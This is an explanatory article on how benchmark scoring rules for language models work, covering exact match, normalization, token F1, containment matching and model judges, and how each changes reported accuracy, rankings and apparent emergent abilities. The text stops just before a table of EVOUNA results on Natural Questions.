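# Exact-Match and Judge-Based Scoring of Language-Model Benchmarks, and How the Choice Changes Reported Results

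## How a benchmark turns a free-text answer into a score

A benchmark for language models is a fixed collection of questions with stored answers, and a model's score is usually the share of questions it answered correctly. Scoring multiple-choice answers is nearly mechanical. When a model answers in its own words, the scoring program needs a rule for which wordings count as correct. These rules differ between programs, so the same answers can receive different scores. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, describes reported accuracy as "a joint product of a model and a scoring rule".

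An item is one question together with its gold answer, the reference answer stored by the benchmark's makers. Some items have several gold answers, known as aliases, because a person or place may have more than one name. The response is the full text that the evaluated model produces. The scoring rule, or scorer, compares the response with the gold answer and returns a verdict, usually correct or incorrect. In a guide to its open-source Evals library, OpenAI (2024) gives a simple example in which the question is what year Obama first won the presidency and the stored "ideal" answer is "2008".

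### Extraction and comparison

Scoring always involves extracting the part of the response that counts as the final answer, then comparing it with the gold answer. lm-evaluation-harness' *Concepts & Architecture* describes how a widely used open-source evaluation program does this. "Filters" run first, for instance using a regular expression (a text-search pattern) to pull a number out of a paragraph. A scorer then compares the filtered text with the gold answer, and the program averages the scores over all items.

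Suppose a benchmark asks "Who painted Nighthawks?", with the gold answer "Edward Hopper", and a model responds "The painter was Edward Hopper, in 1942." A rule that requires the extracted text to equal the gold answer marks this response incorrect if extraction keeps the whole sentence, but correct if extraction keeps only the words between "was" and the comma. An error that seems to come from a strict comparison rule is therefore sometimes caused by poor extraction.

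Extraction is easy to overlook because it often leaves the response unchanged, as when a rule compares the whole response with the gold answer. A judge, meaning a second language model that decides whether the response is correct, extracts and compares in one step, but the program must then extract the verdict from the judge's text. For multiple-choice benchmarks, lm-evaluation-harness can avoid extraction by computing the probability that the model assigns to each option, which leaves no free text to read.

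A benchmark also needs a rule for when extraction fails. According to the *Scoring Policy* of Inspect, an open-source evaluation framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, a response that lacks the required answer pattern counts as incorrect, while an item with an unreadable judge verdict is left out of the accuracy's denominator. In its example, a run of four items produces one correct answer, one incorrect answer, one crash in the scoring code and one unreadable verdict from the judge. The reported accuracy is 1/2 because only two items received a score. This policy is defensible because a judge's failure is not evidence about the evaluated model, but it means that a percentage can rest on fewer items than the benchmark contains.

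### From copied spans to written sentences

Scoring answers by comparing strings suited the systems that researchers first applied it to. *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a reading-comprehension benchmark of 107,785 question-answer pairs on 536 Wikipedia articles. Crowdworkers wrote the questions and highlighted each answer in the passage, so every gold answer is a span of words copied from the text. The systems also answered by choosing a span. *SQuAD* lists easier evaluation among the benefits of this design. It scores answers by exact match, which ignores punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the" but otherwise requires the same words, and by a measure of word overlap that gives partial credit.

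When the system's answer and the gold answer both come from the same passage, a correct answer has few possible wordings, but people still disagree about where the span should begin and end. Rajpurkar and colleagues scored one crowdworker's answers against the other workers' answers and found an exact match on only 77.0% of the test questions. Most of the mismatches came from inessential words, such as "monsoon trough" against "movement of the monsoon trough". So even in the setting that suits it best, exact match rejects many human answers that are essentially correct.

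Exact match rejected more correct answers once models began writing in sentences. For example, "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" may be correct, but it does not equal the gold answer "1995". Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, took 301 questions from a benchmark that supplies no passage, collected answers from twelve systems and judged them by hand. DPR, a system that retrieves passages and copies its answer from them, scored 45.9% by exact match and 58.8% by human judgment. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI that composed its own answers, scored 12.6% and 71.4% respectively.

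Kamalloo and colleagues also ran InstructGPT with 64 sample questions and answers in the prompt. Its exact-match score rose from 12.6% to 33.9%, but its accuracy as judged by humans rose only from 71.4% to 75.8%. The samples seem to have taught the model mainly what form of answer the benchmark expected, so the near-tripling of its exact-match score would overstate how much more it knew.

### Truth, agreement and format

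A verdict of "correct" can mean that the answer is true, that it agrees with the gold answer, or that it follows the required format. On easy items all three coincide, so they can seem like the same thing.

A scorer can reject a correct answer when the list of gold answers is incomplete. One question in the sample that Kamalloo and colleagues used asks for a former name of Beijing. The benchmark stores "Peking", so a scorer that relies only on the stored answer will reject "Jicheng", which is also correct. A scorer can also accept a wrong answer when the gold answer is out of date. For example, the gold answer to a question about the latest series of a television programme was true when it was written, but a model that repeats it years later matches the benchmark and is wrong. Some gold answers are doubtful from the start. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 192 SQuAD questions by hand,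 they disagreed with the crowdworkers' answer, or found no unique answer, in 6.1% of cases.

Format can also affect the score. Pall's benchmark covers Indian financial regulation, and in one of Pall's examples a model computes the right dividend but scores zero because it writes "19,000 crore" where the gold answer reads "Rs. 19,000 crore" (a crore is ten million). A scorer can also test format alone. OpenAI's guide describes an item that asks for valid JSON, a structured data format, and the scorer checks only that the response parses.

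Each of these targets can be the right one to measure. Pall grants that strict string matching is right for someone who will feed the answers into software that breaks on an unexpected format. But a single percentage that mixes format failures with wrong answers is misleading when readers take it for a measure of knowledge. Inspect partly addresses this problem. Its extraction scorers mark a response with a missing answer pattern as incorrect but record the reason as "invalid_response_format", so anyone with the logs can separate the two kinds of failure, though the headline accuracy still combines them.

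*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define what they are measuring before they run anything, and to measure its components separately where they can. It also warns that automation tends to draw evaluators towards whatever a machine can easily score. String matching is a fair example. Comparing an answer with a stored string takes almost no computation, while establishing whether the answer is true is hard, so evaluators end up using the match as a proxy for truth.

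### Six answers to one question

Checking whether a scorer is wrong about a response requires a separate verdict, usually a human label, which is the judgment of people who read the response. Here are six possible responses to "Who painted Nighthawks?", with the verdicts of a reader checking whether the model named the right painter.

| | Response | Reader's verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | "edward hopper." | accept | right name, careless typing |
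| (b) | "The painter was Edward Hopper, in 1942." | accept | right name inside a sentence |
| (c) | "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper." | reject | wrong name, and it denies the right one |
| (d) | "Either Edward Hopper or Norman Rockwell." | reject | no commitment to either name |
| (e) | "Hopper" | accept | the surname is enough to identify him |
| (f) | "Norman Rockwell" | reject | wrong name |

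The reader accepts (a), (b) and (e), so the true score is 3 out of 6, or 50%.

Whether (d) counts as correct is a matter of convention. As a logical statement, "either Edward Hopper or Norman Rockwell" is true. The reader rejects it because the question asked for a painter and the response names two candidates. If such answers were accepted, a model could list every plausible name and never be wrong. A benchmark designed to reward partial knowledge could reasonably accept (d), and the true score would then be 4 out of 6. The benchmark's makers need to choose one convention and state it.

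Human annotators make many choices of this sort. In the study by Kamalloo and colleagues, two annotators judged 1,490 answers. They could use a search engine and weren't told which answers were the gold ones. They disagreed on 202 answers (13.6%), mostly where the question was ambiguous, asked for a list or depended on the date, and a third annotator broke the ties. On questions like these, a scorer that disagrees with one annotator on a tenth of the answers may be doing no worse than a second annotator would.

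### Counting a scorer's errors

With human labels in hand, a scorer can go wrong in exactly two ways. A false positive is a wrong answer that it scores as correct. A false negative is a correct answer that it scores as wrong. Suppose that some scorer accepts (a), (b) and (c) and rejects the rest. Its verdicts fall into four cells:

| | Scorer: correct | Scorer: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
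| Reader accepts | 2 (a, b) | 1 (e), false negative | 3 |
| Reader rejects | 1 (c), false positive | 2 (d, f) | 3 |

Sensitivity, written q1, is the share of correct answers that the scorer accepts, which is 2 out of 3 in the top row. Specificity, written q0, is the share of wrong answers that the scorer rejects, which is also 2 out of 3 in the bottom row. Both are needed because either is easy to maximise alone. For example, a scorer that marks every answer correct has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0.

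This scorer marks 3 of the 6 answers correct, which matches the true score, but two of its verdicts are wrong. The false positive on (c) cancels the false negative on (e). The same scorer would report too low a score for a model that often answered with a bare surname and never with a denial like (c). A correct total is therefore weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct.

The same two rates describe judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the running example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones, so q1 is 0.9 and q0 is 0.7. Such a judge errs towards leniency, which inflates a model's score more when the model gives more wrong answers. Estimating q1 and q0 requires a set of responses labelled by people, because the scorer's own output isn't enough to determine them. In its guide, the International Network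 asks evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. Representativeness matters because a check on one-word answers reveals little about how the scorer will handle paragraphs.

### What evaluation software offers

Few evaluators write a scorer from scratch, and the common packages offer similar kinds of rules. Inspect's *Standard Scorers* lists text matching by equality, position or containment, extraction by regular expression, word overlap, mathematical equivalence and grading by a model. OpenAI's Evals library has rules named match, includes and fuzzyMatch, along with templates for model grading. lm-evaluation-harness' *Scoring & Metrics* covers exact match with switches for case and punctuation, extraction by regular expression and custom scorers that call a judge, and it lets a task run a strict and a flexible pipeline on the same responses.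 OpenAI's *Graders* documents a hosted service with string checks, text-similarity measures and model graders; OpenAI has since made the service's evaluation side read-only and scheduled its shutdown for 30 November 2026. The rules' names don't reliably describe what they do. In Inspect, for example, "match" by default requires only that the response end with the gold answer, while "exact" requires the whole response to equal it.

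## Exact match: normalization, partial credit and rejected correct answers

Raw exact match accepts a response only if it matches the gold answer character for character. It rejects all six responses to "Who painted Nighthawks?". Even (a), "edward hopper.", fails because of two lowercase letters and a full stop, so the score is 0%, compared with 50% from the reader. Most benchmarks that use exact match therefore normalize both strings before comparing them, and many take their normalization steps from SQuAD.

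### The SQuAD recipe

The official SQuAD scoring script, which Hugging Face (a company that hosts models and datasets) keeps in a public copy, puts the response and the gold answer through four steps:

1. Change every letter to lowercase.
2. Delete all punctuation marks.
3. Remove "a", "an" and "the" where they stand as whole words.
4. Reduce each run of white space to a single space and trim the ends.

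The script then tests whether the strings are equal. Response (a) and the gold answer both normalize to "edward hopper", so (a) passes. The other five still fail, so the score is 1 out of 6.

The order of the steps matters. The script removes punctuation before articles, so "10 a.m." becomes "10 am". In the reverse order, it would remove the "a" in "a.m." as an article and leave "10 m".

Deleting a punctuation mark also joins the text on either side of it. This sometimes helps. Kamalloo and colleagues found the answer "P-A-D-A-W-A-N.", which matches the gold answer "Padawan" after normalization. But "s-block" becomes "sblock" and fails to match "s block". The errors are worse with numbers, because the script removes decimal points and minus signs. A gold answer of "3.5" becomes "35", so a response of "35" counts as correct, while "10.0" becomes "100" and no longer matches "10". Similarly,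 "-5" matches "5". A gold answer that consists of the letter "A", such as a blood group, normalizes to an empty string, so an empty response matches it. These errors probably matter little for names and phrases copied from Wikipedia, but they also affect arithmetic benchmarks that reuse the same normalization.

When an item has several gold answers, the script compares the response with each and keeps the best result. For this reason, Rajpurkar and colleagues collected at least three answers for every question in SQuAD's development and test sets. If the Nighthawks item listed "Hopper" as an alias, (e) would pass and the score would rise to 2 out of 6. Aliases can't realistically make (b), "The painter was Edward Hopper, in 1942.", pass, because that whole sentence would have to be listed as a gold answer.

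Normalization removes differences in case and most punctuation, and aliases cover the alternative names that someone listed. Differences in number format and wording still cause mismatches. For example, "Two" doesn't match "2", and "atomic bomb" doesn't match "nuclear weapon".

### Partial credit by word overlap

SQuAD's second measure, token F1, gives credit for shared words. Here a token is simply a word that survives normalization. Let *c* be the number of tokens that the response and the gold answer share, *r* the number in the response and *g* the number in the gold answer. Precision is *c*/*r*, the share of the response that overlaps with the gold answer. Recall is *c*/*g*, the share of the gold answer that turns up in the response. F1 is their harmonic mean:

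F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2*c* / (*r* + *g*)

A repeated word counts as a match only as many times as it appears in both strings. When a question has several gold answers, the script again keeps the highest score, and the benchmark's score is the average over all questions.

Response (b) has six tokens after normalization, "painter was edward hopper in 1942", and shares two with the gold answer. Its F1 is 4/8, or 0.50. Response (c), "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper.", has five tokens and also shares two, so its F1 is 4/7, or 0.57.

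| | Reader's verdict | Raw exact match | Normalized exact match | Token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) "edward hopper." | accept | reject | accept | 1.00 |
| (b) "The painter was Edward Hopper, in 1942." | accept | reject | reject | 0.50 |
| (c) "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper." | reject | reject | reject | 0.57 |
| (d) "Either Edward Hopper or Norman Rockwell." | reject | reject | reject | 0.50 |
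| (e) "Hopper" | accept | reject | reject | 0.67 |
| (f) "Norman Rockwell" | reject | reject | reject | 0.00 |

The wrong answer (c) scores higher than the correct answer (b) because it is one word shorter, and the word "not" lowers its score no more than any other extra word would. A cut-off doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to accept (b) also accepts (c) and (d). The average F1 of 0.54 is close to the reader's 50%, but only because undeserved credit for (c) and (d) offsets the credit that (b) and (e) lost. Token F1 also ignores word order, so "France defeated Germany" gets a perfect score when the reference answer is "Germany defeated France".

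Expanding an abbreviation lowers F1 as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge* (Ho, Boudin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answered "Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)" where the gold answer was "EPA". Exact match rejects this, and the answer's F1 score is 0.4.

Ho and colleagues also compared both scores with human judgments. They ran eight models on four reading-comprehension benchmarks and labelled 1,288 of the answers by hand. The average correlation with the human labels was 0.17 for exact match and 0.36 for F1 with a cut-off at 0.5, while the best of three judges reached 0.85. The models were told to reason step by step, and some surrounded their answers with far more text than others. On HotpotQA, a benchmark whose questions require combining several facts, Mixtral 8x7B scored 7.1% under exact match and Gemma 2 9B scored 56.4%. The best judge gave them 84.6% and 88.7%. Most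 of the 49-point gap under exact match seems to come from how the two models phrase their answers.

A more generous scoring rule, such as comparing meanings instead of words, can bring the total score closer to the truth while making the grading of individual answers worse. BERTScore, an older measure, uses a small language model to compare numerical representations of the words. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) counted a response as correct if its BERTScore was at least 0.5 and checked these verdicts against human labels. On HotpotQA, between 17.7% and 29.7% of all responses were false positives, depending on the model. For one model on another benchmark, BERTScore gave an accuracy of 63.0%, closer to the human figure of 67.0% than string matching's 42.3%, but it agreed with the annotators on individual answers less often than string matching did.

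### A normalization bug on a public leaderboard

Normalization code can reject correct answers. In 2023 Hugging Face expanded its public ranking of open models to include DROP, a benchmark that requires steps such as counting or sorting facts in a paragraph. According to the company's post-mortem, *Open LLM Leaderboard*, the overwhelming majority of models scored below 10 out of 100 on DROP's version of F1, including models that did well on the ranking's other benchmarks.

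In the post-mortem's example, the gold answer is "10". The model wrote "10", then two line breaks, then "Passage: The 2011 census recorded a population of 1,001,360", because it had gone on to imitate the next example in its prompt. The scoring code split this text at spaces, hyphens and vertical bars, but not at line breaks, so "10" and "Passage:" stayed together as one piece. The code then converted every piece that was a number to decimal form. This changed the gold answer to "10.0" but left the piece containing "10" and "Passage:" unchanged, because it was not a number. A later step separated the two words, but the "10" in the response no longer matched the "10.0" in the gold answer, so the correct answer received no credit.

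A second fault was that the evaluation program ended each response at the first full stop. This cut "12.25" to "12", so no model received credit for a decimal answer. The same setting also lowered the F1 of the better models, because they copied the prompt's format and, after answering, began generating a new passage, which added extra words to the response until the first full stop.

Hugging Face cut the stored responses at the first line break and scored them again. The new DROP scores correlated well with the models' other results, but rescoring couldn't restore decimals that lm-evaluation-harness, the program behind the company's leaderboard, had already cut short. Correct scores would have required rerunning more than half of the examples, and the leaderboard's last full update had taken eight years of GPU time, so the company removed DROP instead. The program had followed DROP's official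 scoring code very strictly, so the mistake was not a careless local change.

### How many correct answers exact match rejects

The study by Kamalloo and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest because its newest system was an early InstructGPT, but it remains one of the most careful accounts of which answers exact match rejects. Its 301 questions were sampled at random from the test set of NQ-Open, a benchmark of questions that people typed into Google. Ten of the twelve systems retrieved passages from Wikipedia before answering, and the other two were InstructGPT with and without examples in its prompt. The annotators, who had co-written the paper, judged each distinct answer without knowing which system had produced it.

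Accuracy rose for every system when human labels replaced exact match, by 24 points on average. Six of the twelve show the range:

| System | Exact match | Human label | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, no examples | 12.6% | 71.4% | +58.8 |
| InstructGPT, 64 examples | 33.9% | 75.8% | +41.9 |
| DPR | 45.9% | 58.8% | +12.9 |
| FiD-KD | 50.8% | 73.1% | +22.3 |
| R2-D2 | 52.8% | 71.4% | +18.6 |
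| EMDR² | 53.2% | 73.1% | +19.9 |

The top system also changed, from EMDR², a retrieval system, by exact match to InstructGPT with examples by human label. The human-label margin between the two was 2.7 points, or eight questions, so a different sample might have produced a different winner. InstructGPT without examples rose from last place to a tie for fourth, which is much harder to attribute to chance.

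Kendall's tau measures how closely two rankings agree. It counts the pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the pairs they put in opposite orders, and divides by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. Identical rankings score 1 and unrelated ones score about 0. Against the human ranking, exact match scored 0.23 and F1 scored 0.37. Leaving out the two InstructGPT entries raises the exact-match figure to about 0.66. So exact match ranked the retrieval systems, which answered in similar short phrases, fairly well, but agreed much less with the human ranking when systems with a different answering style were included.

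The annotators also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected:

| Reason for the mismatch | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning in other words | 50.3% | "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" for "B. R. Ambedkar" |
| The question has many valid answers | 20.6% | "the United States Postal Service" as an example of a government monopoly |
| A different level of detail | 15.0% | "1960" for "July 4, 1960" |
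| An ambiguous question or a wrong gold answer | 14% | "Mestizos" as Mexico's largest ethnic group, where the benchmark stores "K'iche" |

Answers that put the gold answer inside an explanation, like (b), fall in the first row and account for only 10.1% of the total. That share would probably be far higher for today's chat models, because most of the systems in this sample gave short answers. No method of comparing strings can fix the problems in the last row, which are ambiguous questions and false gold answers.

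Kamalloo and colleagues found that most of the mismatches were shallow enough for a regular expression to catch. The pattern "(Edward )?Hopper", for example, accepts the painter's name with or without "Edward". They tested seven of the twelve systems on CuratedTREC 2002, a set of 444 questions whose gold answers are already regular expressions. Pattern matching ranked the systems in the same order as the human labels, except that it swapped the two versions of InstructGPT. It still understated accuracy by 9.9 points on average. It also placed LCCmain2002, a question-answering system from 2002, ahead of both InstructGPT versions, whereas the annotators placed it 1.9 and 2.9 points behind them. Patterns recover many of the correct answers that exact match rejects, but someone has to write one for every question.

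The only errors this design can reveal are correct answers that exact match rejected. The annotators added each answer they accepted to the list of gold answers, and the human-label score is the share of responses that match the longer list. Scores therefore could not fall, and a system that repeated a false gold answer, such as "K'iche", still received credit.

Badshah and Sajjad counted both false positives (wrong answers accepted) and false negatives (correct answers rejected). They collected 7,500 responses from five newer models, including Llama 3.1 70B and DeepSeek-V3, on 300 questions from each of five benchmarks, and had three graduate students label them. Their "exact match" is really a containment match, because it accepts any response that contains a gold answer. On four of the benchmarks, false positives made up between 0 and 0.7% of all responses and false negatives between 17.0%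 and 34.7%. Any response that equals the gold answer also contains it, so true exact match would have rejected at least as many correct answers.

Because these percentages are shares of all responses, they understate how often the rule rejects correct ones. The annotators marked 66.3% of Llama's answers on NQ-Open as correct and the rule marked 31.7%, so the rule rejected more than half of the correct answers. Across all five models and five benchmarks, the rule marked an average of 40% of responses as correct and the annotators marked 70%. Only 11 of the 7,500 verdicts were false positives. The rule's sensitivity was therefore about 0.57 and its specificity was above 0.99.

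### Why steady progress can look sudden

All-or-nothing matching can also distort how models appear to improve with size. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted it. Scores for such abilities typically stay near zero over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply.

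*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that the scoring rule often produces this shape. Suppose a correct answer has L tokens, the fragments of text that a model writes one at a time, and the model gets each one right with probability p. If the errors are independent, the whole answer matches with probability p^L. A measure that counts wrong tokens has an expected value of L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises.

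| p, chance that each token is right | Exact match, 1 token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens | Expected wrong tokens out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 17% | 3% | 3 |
| 0.90 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 99% | 95% | 90% | 0.1 |

When per-token accuracy p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, exact match on ten-token answers rises only from 0.1% to 3%. The same increase in p, from 0.7 to 0.9, raises exact match from 3% to 35%. A small test set makes the jump look sharper, because a model with 0.1% accuracy will usually score zero on a benchmark of 100 items.

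The independence assumption is false, as Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge. If a model always got either every token right or every token wrong, exact match would equal p and its curve would not steepen. They therefore tested the prediction on real models. They scored the GPT-3 family's answers to two arithmetic tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, in two ways. Accuracy on the longer answers rose abruptly with model size. Token edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the response into the gold answer, improved smoothly. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance.

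"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also examined the emergent abilities that other researchers had reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks. More than 92% of the reported cases used one of two all-or-nothing measures, exact string match or multiple-choice grade. This suggests that the choice of measure contributes to apparent emergence, but the strength of the evidence depends on how many of the BIG-Bench tasks used those two measures.

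Later work has narrowed the claim. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tested models as training progressed, using two multiple-choice exams, MMLU in English and C-Eval in Chinese. It reports that accuracy began to climb only once the model's general prediction error had dropped below a certain level. Two continuous measures, including the probability the model gave to the correct option, showed the same threshold.

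Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models hundreds of times on an addition task, changing only the random starting point. At many model sizes, the runs split into a group that had learned to add longer numbers than those in training and a group that had not. To check whether exact match had created the split, they replaced it with a continuous counterpart, the model's error on the worst token in each answer, and the two groups remained. The chance that a run would succeed grew gradually with model size, so a researcher who trains one model per size may see a sudden jump even though the average over many runs rises gradually. They found a similar split on MMLU when they partly reset and retrained a small language model 80 times. One group scored close to 0%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because those models had never learned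 to answer in the multiple-choice format.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) also reports that several continuous measures shifted abruptly at the same point in training. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the dispute, concludes that continuous measures smooth out some of the jumps but not others.

Substitutes for exact match have also drawn criticism. Edit distance treats 1,413 as a near miss for 8,413 because only one digit differs, although the error is 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that, on a word-unscrambling task, edit distance correlated poorly with exact match, which is probably what people care about, since a half-unscrambled word is of little use.

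A jump in exact-match scores can thus come from the metric alone, but it may also reflect a real change in the model. To tell the two apart, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) sensibly recommends switching to a continuous score where possible, varying the prompts, removing the examples from the prompt, and looking for internal signs of progress that precede the jump.

### The case for strictness

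Defenders of exact match can argue that a model that ignored the format specified in the prompt failed part of the task. They can add that comparing strings takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time, and that the answers exact match accepts are almost always right.

The point about format holds when the instructions leave only one possible string, as with a year or a whole number, but it is much weaker for phrases. SQuAD's crowdworkers often disagreed about where an answer begins and ends, even though the second group was told to select the shortest span that answered the question. They agreed less on verb phrases, where human F1 on the development set was 82.4%, than on people's names (95.4%) or dates (93.9%). Examples don't settle the wording either. InstructGPT was given 64, and its exact-match score was still 41.9 points below its score from human labels. No reasonable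 format instruction would specify whether to write "Bhimrao Ramji Ambedkar" or "B. R. Ambedkar".

Exact match takes little compute, and anyone who runs the same code on the same responses will get the same score. But two laboratories can both report "exact match" and score the answer "(a)" differently, because only one of them normalizes answers. A repeatable score can also be wrong. Rerunning DROP's scoring code would have rejected the same correct answers, and adding more questions of the same kind would have made the score more precise without correcting it.

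The best-supported claim is that exact match rarely marks wrong answers correct. Even a more lenient rule did so for only 11 of 7,500 responses. The exceptions come mostly from faulty gold answers and from normalization that erases a real difference, such as a decimal point. On a well-kept benchmark, a model's true accuracy is therefore almost always at least as high as its exact-match score. But it can be much higher, and the gap varies widely between models. Exact match understated accuracy by 12.9 points for DPR and 58.8 points for InstructGPT without examples, so it put DPR 33 points ahead even though InstructGPT answered more questions correctly.

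## Containment matching: when the gold answer appears inside a wrong answer

Containment matching counts a response as correct if a gold answer occurs anywhere inside it. It suits chat models better than exact match does, because it accepts full sentences such as "The painter was Edward Hopper, in 1942." But it also accepts a response that mentions Edward Hopper only to deny that he painted the picture.

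### Variants of the rule

Scores labelled "contains", "includes" or "substring match" can come from rules that score the same response differently. A case-sensitive rule searches for the gold answer exactly as the benchmark stores it, while a normalized rule normalizes both strings first. Character containment accepts the gold answer even in the middle of a word, while whole-word containment requires its words to appear complete and in order. One-way containment looks for the gold answer inside the response, and two-way containment also accepts a response found inside the gold answer, such as "Hopper" for "Edward Hopper". A scorer may search the whole response or only part of it, such as the opening tokens or the end.

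The six responses to "Who painted Nighthawks?" show how much these choices matter:

| Rule | Accepts | Score | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-sensitive, one-way | b, c, d | 3 of 6 | 4 (a, c, d, e) |
| Normalized, one-way | a, b, c, d | 4 of 6 | 3 (c, d, e) |
| Normalized, one-way, first three words only | a, d | 2 of 6 | 3 (b, d, e) |
| Normalized, one-way, end of response only | a, c | 2 of 6 | 3 (b, c, e) |
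| Normalized, two-way | a, b, c, d, e | 5 of 6 | 2 (c, d) |

The reader accepts only (a), (b) and (e). Case-sensitive containment gives the same total, 3 out of 6, but four of its six verdicts are wrong. Two-way containment makes the fewest mistakes, but its total is the furthest from the correct one because both mistakes are false positives and don't cancel out. Searching only the first three words misses the painter's name in (b), where it comes later, but still accepts (d), "Either Edward Hopper or Norman Rockwell." Matching by characters or by whole words gives the same verdicts on these six answers.

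Two-way matching gives credit for the bare surname in (e), but it can also accept fragments that identify nobody. "Edward" passes, and if the rule works on characters, so does "Ed". Every string contains the empty string, so the code must check for empty responses separately. Fan, Hao and colleagues (2026) use two-way character matching in *Beyond Math and Code* to test a method of training models on factual questions. They give no credit for empty answers or refusals, but they count an answer as a refusal only if it consists entirely of one of three set phrases, such as "I don't know".

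### How a wrong answer comes to contain the right one

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, also uses response (c), "Norman Rockwell, not Edward Hopper.", to illustrate containment's known weakness. Tran studied what makes a model change its answer when a user replies to it, and scored the answers by normalized, whole-word, two-way containment. One experiment used 139 questions from TriviaQA, a benchmark of quiz questions, that the model Mistral 7B had answered wrongly twice. The next message contained the correct answer. By containment, Mistral corrected itself on 72% of the questions when the user stated the answer, and on 71% when the message presented it as a retrieved note.

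Mistral tended to repeat the supplied answer inside a longer sentence, sometimes only to reject it. When a language model judged the full responses, the two rates fell to 55% and 25%, which removed nearly two-thirds of the apparent success with the retrieved note. Tran's main finding still held, because asking Mistral again without supplying an answer corrected only about 1% of these errors. But the size of the effect depended heavily on the scorer.

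The prompt probably explains why false positives were so common here. When a question only asks who painted *Nighthawks*, wrong answers seldom contain Edward Hopper's name. Once a user, a retrieved document or a list of options has put the name in the prompt, the model can easily repeat it while giving a different answer. Containment matching is therefore riskier for tests of retrieval or persuasion than for plain questions.

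An obvious fix is to filter for negation, and Tran used a regular expression of this kind to screen the other models' answers. Such a filter can catch (c), but a crude version that looks for "not" anywhere also rejects the correct answer "Edward Hopper, not Norman Rockwell". It would also miss the wrong answer "Many people credit Edward Hopper, but Norman Rockwell painted it", which doesn't contain "not".

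Hedging produces false positives even without negation. A model that has narrowed the painter down to four equally likely names will be right a quarter of the time if it gives one, but if it lists all four, containment matching marks the response correct every time.

Containment matching can also accept incomplete answers to questions that ask for several items. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, instructed annotators to reject a response that gives one name when the question asks for four. If the benchmark stores the four names as separate gold answers, containment matching accepts that response because it contains one of them.

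Short gold answers can match by accident. Under character containment, a gold answer of "6" matches "1960", "Iran" matches "Tirana", and "World War I" matches "World War II". If digits were random, a given digit would appear in about 34% of four-digit numbers, and a response with five such numbers would contain it about 88% of the time. Arithmetic benchmarks are especially prone to these matches. For the one Tran included, the scorer compared the last number in the response instead.

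Whole-word matching removes these accidental matches, but it still matches "Virginia" to "West Virginia" and rejects some correct answers. If normalization deletes the apostrophe, "Edward Hopper's painting" becomes "edward hoppers painting", which no longer contains "hopper" as a whole word. Tran found a more consequential case with Llama 3 8B, which continued past its answer into a formatting label. The matcher missed answers that were joined to the label. Scoring only the text before the label changed between 9% and 19% of the verdicts on the model's second-turn answers.

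The gold answer may also turn up in passing. Wang and colleagues give the example of a model asked who wrote *The Great Gatsby*. Its response mentions that Ernest Hemingway and F. Scott Fitzgerald were close friends, then moves on to a book by Hemingway. The response never says who wrote the novel, but it is marked correct because it contains "F. Scott Fitzgerald". A model that reasons in writing before it answers creates many chances for this error, because it may mention the right name and then reject it. Fan and colleagues had models put their reasoning and final answer in separate tags and searched only the answer, which prevents the error as long as the model uses the tags properly.

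### Why longer responses gain

Most of these errors become more likely as responses get longer, because each extra sentence is another chance to mention the gold answer and containment doesn't penalize the other text. Length also helps correct responses. If the gold answer is "Edward Hopper", the response "Hopper" fails one-way containment, while "Edward Hopper (1882–1967) was an American realist" passes. A model that writes longer responses can therefore outscore an equally knowledgeable model that writes shorter ones, because it gets more false positives and fewer false negatives.

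Containment fixes only one kind of false negative, the correct answer with extra words around it. It still rejects a correct answer that doesn't include the gold wording. If the gold answer is "8 September 2010", containment rejects a response that gives the date as "September 8, 2010", because normalization removes the comma but doesn't reorder the words. Synonyms, spelled-out numbers and unlisted names also cause false negatives, as they do under exact match.

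### How often the verdicts are right

The most detailed measurements come from EVOUNA, a set of labelled answers that Wang and colleagues built in 2023. The systems it covers are long out of date, but it contains about 25,000 responses, far more than most checks of a scoring rule. After removing questions whose answers change over time or whose gold answers were garbled, the team had 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from TriviaQA. They kept false gold answers and judged responses against them, so EVOUNA's human labels sometimes reflect agreement with the benchmark rather than truth.

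Five systems answered every question. DPR + FiD retrieves passages and produces a short answer, and the other four were chat or instruction-following models. Wang and colleagues report one "lexical matching" score for all five, but they scored DPR + FiD by exact match and the others by one-way containment. These are the results on Natural Questions:

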